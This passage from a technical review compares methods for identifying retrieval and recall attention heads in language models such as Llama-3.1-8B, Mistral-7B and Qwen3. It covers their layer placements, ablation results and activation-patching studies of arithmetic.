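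Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*. The copy-paste score counts only word-for-word copying, so it can miss heads that find a relevant passage the model then paraphrases or reasons about.

### The query-focused score

Zhang and colleagues measure attention while the model reads the question, before it has written anything:

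$$S_{\text{query}}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{d \in D^*} \sum_{t_q \in q} \sum_{t_d \in d} A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$$

Here *q* is the question, *D\** is the set of documents that contain the relevant information, and *A* is the attention weight from a question token to a document token. The score is the share of attention that the question's tokens give to the documents in *D\**, averaged over the question and then over many examples. A head scores high if it attends to the right passage, whether or not the answer repeats any of the passage's words. The head that divides its attention 60 to 40 between a sink and the right passage now scores 0.4 instead of zero.

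Finding the heads took only 70 examples, all from LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the top 32 heads by this score made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 copy-paste heads did much less harm, which is surprising because those heads were identified using the needle test.

The two sets shared eight heads. Two random sets of 32 from this model's 1,024 heads would share one on average, so the scores are related, but they mostly pick out different heads. One plausible explanation is that retrieval has at least two steps, with some heads locating the passage as the model reads the question and others copying the words out when it answers. If the locating heads fail, the copying heads may not attend to the right passage, and masking the locating heads would then do more damage even on a pure copying task. This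 would also put the two kinds of head at different depths.

### The contrastive score

A head can attend strongly to the right document and even more strongly to a wrong one. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use attention to sort search results, which is what Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, set out to do. Their contrastive, or CoRe, score compares the right document with its rivals:

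$$S_{\text{CoRe}}(h) = \frac{\exp(s^h(d^+)/t)}{\exp(s^h(d^+)/t) + \sum_{d^- \in D^-} \exp(s^h(d^-)/t)}$$

The term *s^h(d)* is the attention from the question's tokens to document *d*, as in the query-focused score. The right document is *d⁺*, the wrong ones are in *D⁻*, and the temperature *t* sets how sensitive the score is to differences.

In an example with two documents and *t* at 0.1, head A gives 0.30 of its attention to the right document and 0.29 to the wrong one, while head B gives 0.10 and 0.01. The query-focused score is higher for head A (0.30 against 0.10), but the contrastive score is higher for head B (0.71 against 0.52) because the gap between its attention to the two documents is 0.09, compared with 0.01 for head A.

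Tran and colleagues computed the score on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each question came with one right passage and 49 wrong ones that a search system had found similar to it. They ranked documents by the attention of the top eight heads alone. On BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks, the average ranking quality with Llama-3.1-8B was 52.1 out of 100 for the contrastive heads, 51.3 for the query-focused heads, 50.0 for the copy-paste heads and 50.2 for all heads together. The contrastive heads led the query-focused heads by the most on Quora (82.3 to 74.6), where the task is to find duplicate questions among many near-duplicates.

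Most of these differences are small. The copy-paste heads rank documents about as well as the whole model does, so some information about relevance can be read from many heads. The heads picked out by the three scores differ much more in location.

### Eight heads per score

Tran and colleagues list the layer and head number of the top eight heads under each score for two 32-layer models. The table gives the layers of these heads, counted from 0 to 31, with their mean and standard deviation.

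| Model | Score | Layers of the top eight heads | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copy-paste | 5, 8, 15, 16, 16, 16, 24, 27 | 15.9 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Query-focused | 13, 13, 14, 14, 14, 16, 17, 20 | 15.1 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Contrastive | 8, 13, 13, 13, 13, 14, 14, 14 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Copy-paste | 12, 12, 18, 18, 18, 18, 28, 30 | 19.3 | 6.6 |
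| Mistral-7B | Query-focused | 15, 16, 16, 18, 18, 19, 19, 20 | 17.6 | 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Contrastive | 9, 12, 12, 15, 15, 15, 16, 18 | 14.0 | 2.8 |

Heads scattered evenly over the 32 layers would have a mean layer of 15.5 and a standard deviation of 9.2. Llama's eight copy-paste heads have a mean layer of 15.9, but they range from layer 5 to layer 27, and eight heads drawn at random would quite often be as tightly packed. Their mean is close to what even scattering would give, so it is no evidence that they cluster in the middle layers.

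The query-focused heads have nearly the same mean layer, 15.1, but they cluster, with all eight between layers 13 and 20. Eight random heads would all fall within some span of eight layers only about once in 4,000 draws. The contrastive heads cluster at least as tightly, with seven of the eight in layers 13 and 14. Whether retrieval heads cluster in Llama-3.1-8B therefore depends on the score, even though all three scores use the same attention weights.

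The query-focused and contrastive lists are better evidence than Ma and colleagues' classifier heatmap that this model's retrieval heads sit in the middle layers. The lists give exact layers, and their head scores don't include a layer average.

Eight heads are a small sample, though, and the rankings differ most at the top. In Llama, the contrastive and copy-paste lists share none of their top eight heads but 16 of their top 32. The contrastive and query-focused lists share 27 of their top 32. The difference in spread might therefore be smaller in longer lists.

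The examples used to find the heads also affect which ones score highest. Of the top 32 contrastive heads, 27 are also among the top 32 query-focused heads and 16 are among the top 32 copy-paste heads, so the query-focused and copy-paste lists must share at least 11 heads. Zhang and colleagues, who used different questions for the query-focused score, found only eight shared heads in the same model. The contrastive lists seem fairly stable when the examples change. When Tran and colleagues replaced Natural Questions with questions from biomedicine, finance or fact-checking, at least six of the top eight heads stayed the same.

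### Heads that share keys

Mistral's copy-paste list seems to have its own cluster, since four of the eight heads on the list are heads 0 to 3 of layer 18. Mistral-7B uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads in a layer share the same keys and values. Each layer has 32 heads but only eight sets of keys and values, and each set serves four consecutive heads. The four heads in layer 18 therefore share one set, so they are not independent finds.

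They still have separate queries, so they can attend to different tokens. But if the shared keys make a needle easy to find, they do so for all four heads. Heads 6 and 7 of layer 12, also on the list, share a set too. Counting each shared set once leaves layers 12, 18, 28 and 30, with a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 8.5. That is close to the 9.2 of an even scatter, so the layers no longer look clustered.

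Llama-3.1-8B has the same arrangement, and there it brings the query-focused and contrastive lists closer together. The two lists have three heads in common, and two more of the contrastive heads, both in layer 14, share keys with a query-focused head. Studies that count heads by layer should probably count shared sets of keys too, because one set shared by several heads can look like a cluster of heads.

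### Conflicting placements in 2026

Work from 2026 places retrieval heads deeper than Tran and colleagues do, but it uses other scores and, for the most part, other models.

*Full Attention Strikes Back*, the study that found high scores almost exclusively in the second half of two Qwen3 models, was about making long prompts cheaper to process. Its score needs no question. It comes from a long document with the same needle near the beginning and again at the end, and it measures how much attention the later copy gives to the earlier one:

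$$R_h = \frac{1}{|N_{\text{post}}|} \sum_{t \in N_{\text{post}}} \sum_{j \in N_{\text{pre}}} A_h(t, j)$$

The two sets *N* are the token positions of the later and the earlier needle. A head scores well by recognising a repeated passage, which is close to what induction heads do. A head that finds an answer from a differently worded question might score poorly.

The paper's explanation for the late placement is that early layers deal with local context and only later layers have representations stable enough for reliable long-range search. But one of the three retrieval heads it examines in detail is in layer 2 of 48. The three also differ greatly in how widely they spread their attention. In a text of 64,000 tokens, 90 per cent of the attention falls on 21 tokens for a head in layer 43, 10,468 for the layer-2 head and 24,621 for a head in layer 24. The paper classes roughly 15 per cent of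 all heads as retrieval heads, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for Wu and colleagues. This larger set probably contains several kinds of head, and the claim about depth fits some of them better than others.

In the same study, only the retrieval heads can see the whole prompt. The other heads see the first few tokens and the most recent 8,192. When the share of retrieval heads fell from 15 to 10 per cent, accuracy on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, dropped from 88.2 to 79.3 per cent, while the score on a hard multi-needle retrieval test dropped by only 1.4 points. Solutions to the mathematics questions can run to thousands of tokens, so the model may have to look back at its own earlier steps. As with GSM8K, heads that score highly for retrieval also matter for mathematics.

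In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) ran the copy-paste test in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 18 of the top 50 copy-paste heads were in the last three layers, compared with about five if the heads were spread evenly. This is the deepest placement of retrieval heads in any of these studies, but the score may favour late heads, because a head can score well by matching a word that earlier heads have already retrieved.

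They also defined "retrieval-transition" heads, using a needle in one language and an answer in another. A head gets credit if its largest weight falls on the English word in the needle that matches the German word the model is writing. A separate language model matches the words. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest of these heads were mostly in layers 14 to 23, well before the layers with the most copying. Patel and colleagues link this to the idea that multilingual models use a largely English-like internal form in their middle layers and convert it to the target language later. A head that fetches the meaning of an English word has to act before that conversion, while a head that copies a word unchanged can act just before the output.

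Masking the top 25 retrieval-transition heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K, by an average of 54 points across four languages. This was about two and a half times the drop from masking the top 25 copy-paste heads. Each question and its answer were in the same language, so translation can't explain this result. Retrieval-transition heads, which fetch meaning, seem to matter more for word problems than copy-paste heads, which copy text.

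Patel and colleagues set their threshold for a retrieval head at 0.01 and attribute it to Wu and colleagues, who used 0.1. At the lower threshold, 203 of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B (26 per cent) count as retrieval heads in at least one language, so the head counts of the two studies are not comparable. The threshold doesn't affect the placements by layer, which use the top 50 heads.

Answering a multi-hop question requires using one document to find the next. To find a princess's paternal grandmother, for example, a system first has to learn who her father was. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored heads by the amount of attention from the question to the clue that leads to the next document. The formula is almost the same as the query-focused one, with the clue in place of the whole document. High scores were concentrated in the middle-to-late layers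 of Qwen3-Embedding-4B.

Song and colleagues then took the eight best heads from each layer and tested, separately for each layer, how well the clues from those heads led to the right next document. Success was low in layers 4 to 12, rose from layer 13, and peaked at layer 23 of 36. This is a fairer comparison of depth than most, because every layer contributes the same number of heads. But the model is an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector for search and does not write answers. Song and colleagues say their results give no causal explanation of how such models reason.

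*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* sorts heads by a weighted sum of features of their attention patterns. A head's "fact-retrieval" score depends mainly on how much it attends to the truth values in the prompt. Concentrated attention raises the score, while attending to punctuation or staying within one clause lowers it. In Qwen3-8B, 175 heads received this label.

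Two choices in that study affect how to interpret its layer counts. The candidates included the best heads from every layer as well as the best overall, so some heads were bound to appear at every depth. This would flatten a peak more than create one, so the peak of these heads from the middle into the late layers is probably real. The inconsistent definition of "middle" is a bigger problem. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have 32 layers, but "middle" covers layers 14 to 23 in Mistral and 9 to 15 in Llama, where the boundaries follow the stages observed in that model. A head in layer 16 is therefore "middle" in Mistral and "late" in Llama, and agreement between models on such labels results partly from how the boundaries were chosen.

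Relative depth removes this ambiguity, as far as the published figures allow.

| Source | Model | What the score rewards | Where the high scores are | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Telling the right passage from similar ones | Layers 8 to 14 of 32 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | Finding a clue to the next document | Best results at layer 23 of 36 | 0.64 |
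| Patel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Matching a word to its translation | Mostly layers 14 to 23 of 28 | 0.50 to 0.82 |
| Patel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Copying a word unchanged | 18 of the top 50 in the last three of 28 layers | 0.89 to 0.96 |
| *Full Attention Strikes Back* | Two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters | Recognising a repeated passage | Almost all in the second half of 48 layers | 0.50 and above |

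The "middle layers" of Qwen2.5-7B in Patel and colleagues' account would count as the second half in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, so some of the conflict is only about wording. The rest is real, because no single band of depth contains the high-scoring heads from all five rows.

### Cutting off the upper layers

If the heads that matter for a task are all in the lower half of a model, the model should be able to do the task without its upper half. Tran and colleagues removed the final 50 per cent of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and found that ranking with the contrastive heads was nearly as good as before. Ranking also used about 40 per cent less memory and took 20 per cent less time. With query-focused or copy-paste heads, ranking stayed good only until 30 to 40 per cent of the layers were removed.

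For Llama, this result follows from where the heads are. All eight contrastive heads are in layer 14 or below, and the cut begins at layer 16, so it cannot change their attention weights. The same cut removes three of the eight query-focused heads and five of the eight copy-paste heads, which explains why those rankings get worse. Mistral is a better test because it still ranks well after losing two of its eight contrastive heads.

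Cutting 60 per cent of Llama's layers would leave it with one head from the list, in layer 8. Tran and colleagues report that the contrastive ranking still beat the ranking that uses all heads. Unless they chose new heads for the shortened model, a single head a quarter of the way up the full model was enough to produce that result.

Ranking documents probably needs less depth than answering a question because the model doesn't have to produce any words. A program ranks the documents by adding up the attention that a few heads give to each one while the model reads the question. To answer, the model must also find the right words within the document, bring them to the final position and turn them into a high score for the next token. Each step depends on the one before, so it needs a later layer. Tran and colleagues give a similar explanation, that middle layers hold richer information about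 meaning and later layers are more involved in generating tokens, but the studies they cite are of BERT, which doesn't generate text by predicting the next token.

The average depths fit this account. In both Llama and Mistral, the contrastive heads are the shallowest on average and the copy-paste heads the deepest, and one would expect locating to come before copying. However, the copy-paste heads are too scattered for their averages to be strong evidence.

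Heads that locate two numbers in a long document should come before the heads or MLP blocks that add them. But a head in the last three layers that copies words into the answer comes too late to supply numbers for a sum at the same token. Researchers may therefore find that retrieval comes before arithmetic if their score picks out locating heads, but could find the opposite in the same model if it picks out copying heads.

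## Scores based on what heads contribute to the answer

Attribution methods estimate how much each head contributed to the logit of the token that the model produced. Attention patterns don't measure this, because a head can attend to the right word without writing anything that helps the model output it. Unlike attention patterns, attribution can score heads for recall as well as retrieval, because every answer has a logit, whether the model found it in the prompt or learned it in training.

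### Tracing a logit back to the heads

The simplest kind of attribution counts only what a head adds directly to the answer token's logit. Apart from a final rescaling, this is the dot product of the head's output with that token's unembedding vector. If the answer is "Paris", a head whose output points in the direction of the "Paris" unembedding vector scores highly, whichever tokens it attends to. The method leaves out indirect effects, which biases it towards late layers.

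Relevance propagation also counts indirect contributions. It passes the answer's logit backwards through the network and at each step divides it among the inputs, roughly in proportion to what each one supplied. If two inputs added 3 and 1 to a sum, the first gets three quarters of the relevance. An early head whose output feeds a later head therefore gets some of the credit. Parts of a transformer, such as the softmax, are not sums, so the method needs approximate rules for them.

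### In-context heads and parametric heads

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) uses relevance propagation to compare the heads that contribute to answers from a text with those that contribute to answers from memory. It covers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B.

The questions came from NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the right answer in a Wikipedia passage with a wrong one, so that it is clear when a model has used the text. One passage names Jacques Cousteau as the writer of "Knockin' on Heaven's Door", and a model that answers "Jacques Cousteau" can only have got this from the passage. For answers from memory, the model was given the question without a passage, and only the cases it answered correctly were kept.

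The relevance of head *h* to an answer, *R^h*, is the sum of all the positive relevance that its output receives, over every token position. The difference score compares the two conditions:

$$D(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{open book}}\left[R^h(y_{\text{counterfactual}})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{closed book}}\left[R^h(y_{\text{correct}})\right]$$

The 100 heads with the highest scores are the in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the parametric heads, which contribute most when the model answers from its weights. Each set is about 10 per cent of the heads in Llama and Mistral and 15 per cent in Gemma.

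A head with a relevance of 5 in the first condition and 1 in the second scores 4. A head with a relevance of 5 in both scores zero and is in neither set, even if it matters a lot for both kinds of answer. The two sets can't overlap, so their separation is no evidence that retrieval and recall use different heads. Kahardipraja and colleagues acknowledge that some heads in the middle of the ranking are not specialised for either role.

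### What each set does when removed

Ablation gives better evidence. Removing 20 relevant heads from Llama lowered performance by 14 to 64 per cent, depending on the dataset and the type of text, and removing 100 lowered it by 44 to 69 per cent. Removing random heads had almost no effect. The heads were selected using only NQ-Swap, but their effect was just as clear on the TriviaQA dataset. Removing 20 in-context heads lowered performance about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by the copy-paste score.

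Removing the parametric heads hardly affected answers from a text. When the text was counterfactual, Llama gave the answer in the text more often, and its score (the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply) rose from 68.7 to 76.4 per cent. Presumably, what the model had learned about Bob Dylan interfered less with its use of the passage about Cousteau.

In the reverse test, removing the in-context heads also made closed-book answers noticeably worse, even though there was no passage to read. Kahardipraja and colleagues attribute this to the model still having to process the question, which some in-context heads do. To find such heads, they measured relevance at particular tokens. "Task heads" are the 40 heads with the most relevance on the question's tokens, and "retrieval heads", in this study, are the 40 with the most relevance on the answer's tokens in the passage.

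An experiment with short biographies supports the distinction. Kahardipraja and colleagues recorded the output of Llama's task heads after a question such as "At which date was he born?", then inserted it into the model as it processed another person's biography without a question. The model answered the original question for the new person, scoring 94.8 per cent, against 18.0 per cent with random heads. To test the retrieval heads, they hid the title of a poem in a biography and forced the heads to attend to it. The model then produced the title, scoring 93.5 per cent, against 15.9 per cent with random heads. This shows that the retrieval heads copy whatever they attend to, but it doesn't show how they find the text to copy.

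In a further ablation, Kahardipraja and colleagues removed in-context heads while the prompt contained a counterfactual passage, and measured how often the model returned to the true answer. The results suggest that removing these heads impairs recall more in some models than in others.

| In-context heads removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 12.0% | 13.3% |
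| 20 | 24.1% | 35.6% | 27.7% |
| 60 | 35.1% | 37.6% | 20.3% |
| 100 | 16.9% | 45.9% | 9.2% |

If these heads only read the passage, removing more of them should raise the score until it levels off. That is roughly what happened in Mistral, which ended close to the 46.3 per cent it scores with no passage. In Llama and Gemma the score rose and then fell, so the longer lists probably include heads used for recall too. Retrieval and recall seem easier to separate by head in Mistral than in the other two.

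### Parametric heads on both sides

Kahardipraja and colleagues' maps show a similar layout in all three models, with a band of in-context heads in the middle layers and parametric heads in the early and late layers. The paper gives no counts by layer, so readers have to judge the band's width from the maps.

If this is right, parametric and in-context heads sit at different depths, but neither kind comes first. Researchers who compare only average layers could conclude that retrieval and recall sit at the same depth. For example, parametric heads at relative depths of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same mean as in-context heads at 0.5. Researchers who look only at the lower half of the layers could conclude that recall comes first.

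The band of in-context heads also varies with depth. Kahardipraja and colleagues summed the relevance in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, separately for the question's tokens and for the answer's tokens in the passage. Relevance to the question peaks in the middle layers, and relevance to the answer peaks in deeper ones. The step that fetches the answer therefore comes late in this model, whereas Ma and colleagues used a heatmap of the same model to place retrieval heads in the middle.

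The classifier in *Cognitive Mirrors* may have picked out some heads because they carry the question's instruction. Such a head indicates which kind of subquestion the model is answering, even if it retrieves nothing. If so, many of the paper's mid-layer "retrieval heads" would be task heads in the Atlas. Nobody has compared the two lists, but it would be easy because they cover the same 1,024 heads.

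### Heads that write the answer

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used direct attribution to find heads that help when the answer isn't simply the word to copy. They tested on NoLiMa, a needle-in-a-haystack benchmark whose questions share few or no words with the needle. For example, the needle might connect a character called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask which character has been to France. A head might read from "Eiffel Tower" and write towards "Yuki", but the copy-paste score doesn't count this as retrieval. The best head's average copy-paste score was 0.97 with ordinary needles but only 0.03 on NoLiMa.

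For each position *j* that a head reads while the model writes answer token *y* at position *i*, the contribution is

$$\varphi_{ij} = a_{ij}\,(x_j W_V W_O)\cdot u_y$$

where *u_y* is the unembedding vector of *y*. This is the attention weight multiplied by how far the head's output from that position points towards the answer. In Gema and colleagues' illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" 30 per cent of its attention but writes nothing towards "Yuki", so its contribution is about zero. Another gives it only 8 per cent but adds 1.3 to Yuki's logit.

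Some heads raise the answer's logit regardless of what the needle contains, for instance because the answer is a common word. The score therefore subtracts what a stretch of ordinary text of the same length contributes:

$$S_h = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j \in N} \varphi_{ij} - \frac{|N|}{n-|N|}\sum_{j \notin N} \varphi_{ij}\right]$$

Here *N* is the set of needle positions and *n* is the number of positions in the whole text. Suppose that a needle of 12 tokens adds 4.7 to the logit and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total. Twelve of those other tokens add about 0.23 on average, so the head scores 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47 for that step.

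Gema and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring heads by replacing their queries with an average query, which stopped the heads from directing attention based on content. In Qwen3-8B, ablating 50 of these heads (about 4 per cent of the model's heads) reduced the NoLiMa score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating 50 copy-paste heads reduced it only to 0.292, and ablating random heads made little difference.

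This could be circular, because the method selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so removing them is bound to lower it. To check this, Gema and colleagues also removed the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which contribute to the answer's logit mainly from outside the needle. Performance stayed near the baseline, so the effect of removing heads depends on where their contribution comes from.

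It is less clear how much the method gains from measuring what heads write. Removing heads chosen by a version that used the same subtraction but only attention weights reduced Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, removing 20 heads chosen by this version lowered the score more than the full method did (to 0.118, compared with 0.369). Much of the advantage over the copy-paste score seems to come from dropping the requirement that words match.

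### Recall and arithmetic without the retrieval heads

Gema and colleagues also tested the models on questions that need no long text. These covered which country a city belongs to, well-known people and things, and sums such as "What is 47 + 23?" Accuracy stayed near the baseline after the same ablation. This test is half of the cross-test that Ma and colleagues did not run, and it shows that a model can still add after losing its ability to find an answer in a long text.

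Gema and colleagues' arithmetic result seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that masking copy-paste heads hurt performance on word problems. The difference is probably due to the tasks, since a word problem requires the model to pick the relevant numbers out of a story, while "47 + 23" contains little else. The arithmetic result suggests that other heads can carry the two numbers to the answer's position. The sums may also have been too easy to reveal moderate damage, and Gema and colleagues' main measure averages arithmetic with the two recall tasks, which would make a drop in arithmetic alone look smaller.

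The experiment didn't include the reverse test, selecting heads for arithmetic and checking whether retrieval still works without them. It therefore shows that these retrieval heads are specialised, but not whether specialised arithmetic heads exist or where they are.

### Near the top, in four models of six

All six models use grouped-query attention, so Gema and colleagues also averaged the scores over each group of heads that share keys. The table shows where the ten highest-scoring groups are, with layers counted from zero.

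| Model | Layers of the top ten groups | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29 to 34 of 36 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30 to 38 of 40 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 to 62 of 64 | 0.84 to 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41 to 53 of 62 | 0.66 to 0.85 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 27 to 57 of 64 | 0.42 to 0.89 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 to 47 of 48 | 0.00 to 0.98 |

The three Qwen models agree closely, but the two Gemma models do not. In the smaller Gemma model, the top groups range from the first layer to the last. Gema and colleagues warn against using the map to locate retrieval as a whole.

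Activation patching gives some support for the late placement. This method involves restoring one head at a time in a run where the needle is missing or scrambled, and measuring how far the right answer recovers, so it counts indirect effects as well as direct ones. The ten most effective heads were in layers 22 to 35 of Qwen3-8B, mostly in the last three layers, and in layers 35 to 45 of Gemma-3-12B. Only two of the ten in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also among the top ten by logit contribution, so the two methods agree much better on the region than on the individual heads. Patching did not support the layer-0 heads in Gemma-3-12B, which may have high logit-contribution scores only because direct attribution ignores everything that happens after them.

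For Qwen3-8B, this placement makes it hard to argue that arithmetic heads sit above retrieval heads. Only the last layer is above layer 34, which leaves almost no room for arithmetic heads above the heads that write the retrieved answer. Arithmetic heads could still sit above the heads that locate a passage, which this score was not designed to find.

### Recall in steps

Recall involves MLP blocks as well as attention heads. The usual account goes back to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) and has two main stages, at different token positions. In a prompt such as "The capital of France is", early and middle MLP blocks first add facts about the subject, "France", to the representations at its tokens. Later, attention heads carry the requested fact to the last position, where the model produces its answer.

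*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example of how an MLP block might do this. One neuron responds to "Golden Gate Bridge", and a large learned weight connects it to a feature meaning "in San Francisco". Whenever the neuron is active, the block adds that feature to the residual stream, without needing an attention head.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, described the later stage in more detail, and somewhat differently. They gave GPT-2 small 225 prompts about capital cities and decoded the residual stream at the last position after each layer. The country's name became noticeable at layer 9 (layers are numbered 0 to 11), and at layer 10 the capital became more probable than the country. They used patching to identify head 8 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer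 10. Both heads attend mainly to the country, and the more they attend to it, the more strongly they write its name at the last position (correlations 0.77 and 0.90). A deep MLP block then moves the residual stream from the country towards its capital.

The two accounts differ on when the fact appears. In the 2023 account, "Paris" is already available at the "France" token before any head fetches it. In Lv and colleagues' account, the heads mostly fetch "France", and "Paris" comes afterwards. Both could be partly right, and head 8 of layer 9 falls between them. Its value and output matrices turn some country names into their capitals, even when the head receives only the country's raw embedding. The head finds "France" in the prompt, which is retrieval, and partly converts it to "Paris", which is recall, so assigning it to only one function would be arbitrary.

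The parametric heads of the Atlas show something similar. Kahardipraja and colleagues took the output of these heads at the end of "John Backus was born in" and inserted it into a question about Helena Bonham Carter's occupation. Llama answered "computer scientist", Backus's occupation. The original prompt was about his birthplace, so the heads must have carried more general information about Backus, which the rest of the model used to answer the new question. Such transfers scored 38.8 per cent in Llama, against 6.7 per cent with random heads. Kahardipraja and colleagues describe parametric heads as storing knowledge, but the experiment fits equally well with heads that carry knowledge stored in MLP blocks.

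### Newer tests of the early stage

Much of the evidence for the stepwise account came from GPT-style models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested it on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They added noise to the subject's embedding, which made the model less likely to give the right answer, and then restored the output of one attention or MLP block at a time. Restoring early MLP blocks at the subject's last token helped most in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, while restoring early attention blocks helped most in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

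The Qwen result is less secure than the others. In a second test, Choe and colleagues restored the whole state but kept the attention output corrupted, and this made little difference. They decided that the test had failed to suppress attention properly. They then ran a third test, in which they deleted the attention or MLP output in five consecutive layers, and its results matched those of the first.

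If the difference is real, the first stage of recall would be early in all four families, but in GPT and Llama it would mostly happen in MLP blocks, which a map of attention heads leaves out. A study that looked only at heads could find early recall heads in Qwen but few in Llama, and wrongly conclude that recall happens at different depths in the two.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both stages using a fast approximation to patching. In all the language models it covers, the effects came from early layers at the subject's tokens and from middle-to-late layers at the last token. In LLaVA-style models, which add image input to a language model, the effects came only from the middle-to-late layers at the last token. These models can evidently answer without the early stage, but the study links its absence to their difficulty in recalling facts about things they see.

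### Heads that change sides

A head's role can also depend on how the text is worded. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2b false statements about capital cities, either as a single sentence containing the wrong city or as a coherent paragraph arguing for it. They then removed heads one at a time.

Removing head 3 of layer 9 raised the probability of the city in the text by 0.13 when the text was a single sentence, so the head had been supporting the model's memory. When the text was a paragraph, removing it lowered that probability by 0.17, so the head had been supporting the text. Two of the four heads with the largest effect in the single-sentence test reversed in this way. Which heads are identified as parametric might therefore depend on the kind of text used.

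The effects of removing heads were not additive either. When the text was a paragraph, the model gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the single best head raised this to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues attribute this to later heads responding differently once the earlier ones have changed. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) takes their results to mean that the division into heads for context and heads for memory does not generalise well.

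This evidence is narrower than the Atlas's, since the head-by-head figures come from one small model and one kind of fact. It also covers only the heads with the largest effects in one test. The Atlas averages over thousands of varied questions, and its sets of heads transferred to a second dataset, so some heads probably do tend to favour one source. But a head's label describes only its average behaviour over a particular set of prompts.

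### Depth, head or token position

Depth alone doesn't separate retrieval from recall. In the Atlas, parametric heads lie both above and below the band of in-context heads, and the model moves the answer to a retrieval question out of the passage in deep layers. Recall finishes in much the same part of the model, where heads in the middle-to-late layers move information to the last position.

Retrieval and recall are easier to tell apart by head than by depth, at least for the most specialized heads. Removing the retrieval heads that Gema and colleagues identified left recall intact, and removing the parametric heads, which recall stored facts, barely affected answers from a text. The heads that read the question fall in between, since both processes need them. So do heads whose role changes with the prompt, such as some in Gemma-2b.

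Recall and retrieval differ most clearly in the early layers at the subject's tokens. To recall the capital of France from its weights, a model has to add facts about France at the "France" token, or at least find the capital at some point before it answers. Retrieval doesn't need this step because the answer is already in the prompt, where a head can collect it. Token position and depth together therefore distinguish recall from retrieval better than depth alone, but only for this first stage, and the evidence is strongest for GPT and Llama models.

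The Atlas's difference score cannot show whether the early and late parametric heads belong to the two stages of recall, because it adds up each head's relevance over all positions. An early parametric head that works at the subject's tokens and a late one that works at the last token get the same label. Scoring the heads separately at those two positions would test this, and the method already computes relevance at every position before summing.

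## Interventions that trace an arithmetic answer through the layers

To answer "36 + 62 =", a model needs attention heads to bring both numbers to the equals sign, but the heads don't have to add them. If MLP blocks do the addition, it can happen in late layers even though the heads that supply the numbers are in middle layers. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by changing one component at a time and measuring how the answer changes.

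### Swapping one sum for another

Later work builds on the account of Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They used activation patching on GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. They ran the model on one sum, say 36 + 62, and saved the output of every attention block and MLP block at every token. Then they ran it on another sum, say 25 + 14, and inserted one of the saved outputs. If this made 98 more likely and 39 less likely, the inserted output carried information about the first sum. The indirect effect of a component *z* is

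$$IE(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*_z(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*_z(r')}{P^*_z(r')}\right]$$

where *r* is the result of the first sum, *r'* is the result of the second, and *P* and *P\** are the model's probabilities before and after the insertion. If 98 rises from 0.01 to 0.05 and 39 falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the effect is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5.

The interventions had large effects in three places: the first MLP block at the tokens of the two numbers, attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and MLP blocks around layer 20 at the last token.

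This doesn't show which components calculate, because a component that only carries 36 and 62 also changes the answer. Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pairs of sums that have the same result, such as 36 + 62 and 41 + 57. A component that carries the numbers should still have an effect, while one that carries the result should have very little. The effects of attention followed much the same pattern across layers as before, but those of the MLP blocks at layers 19 and 20 dropped sharply. Attention apparently brings in the numbers, and these MLP blocks add information about the result.

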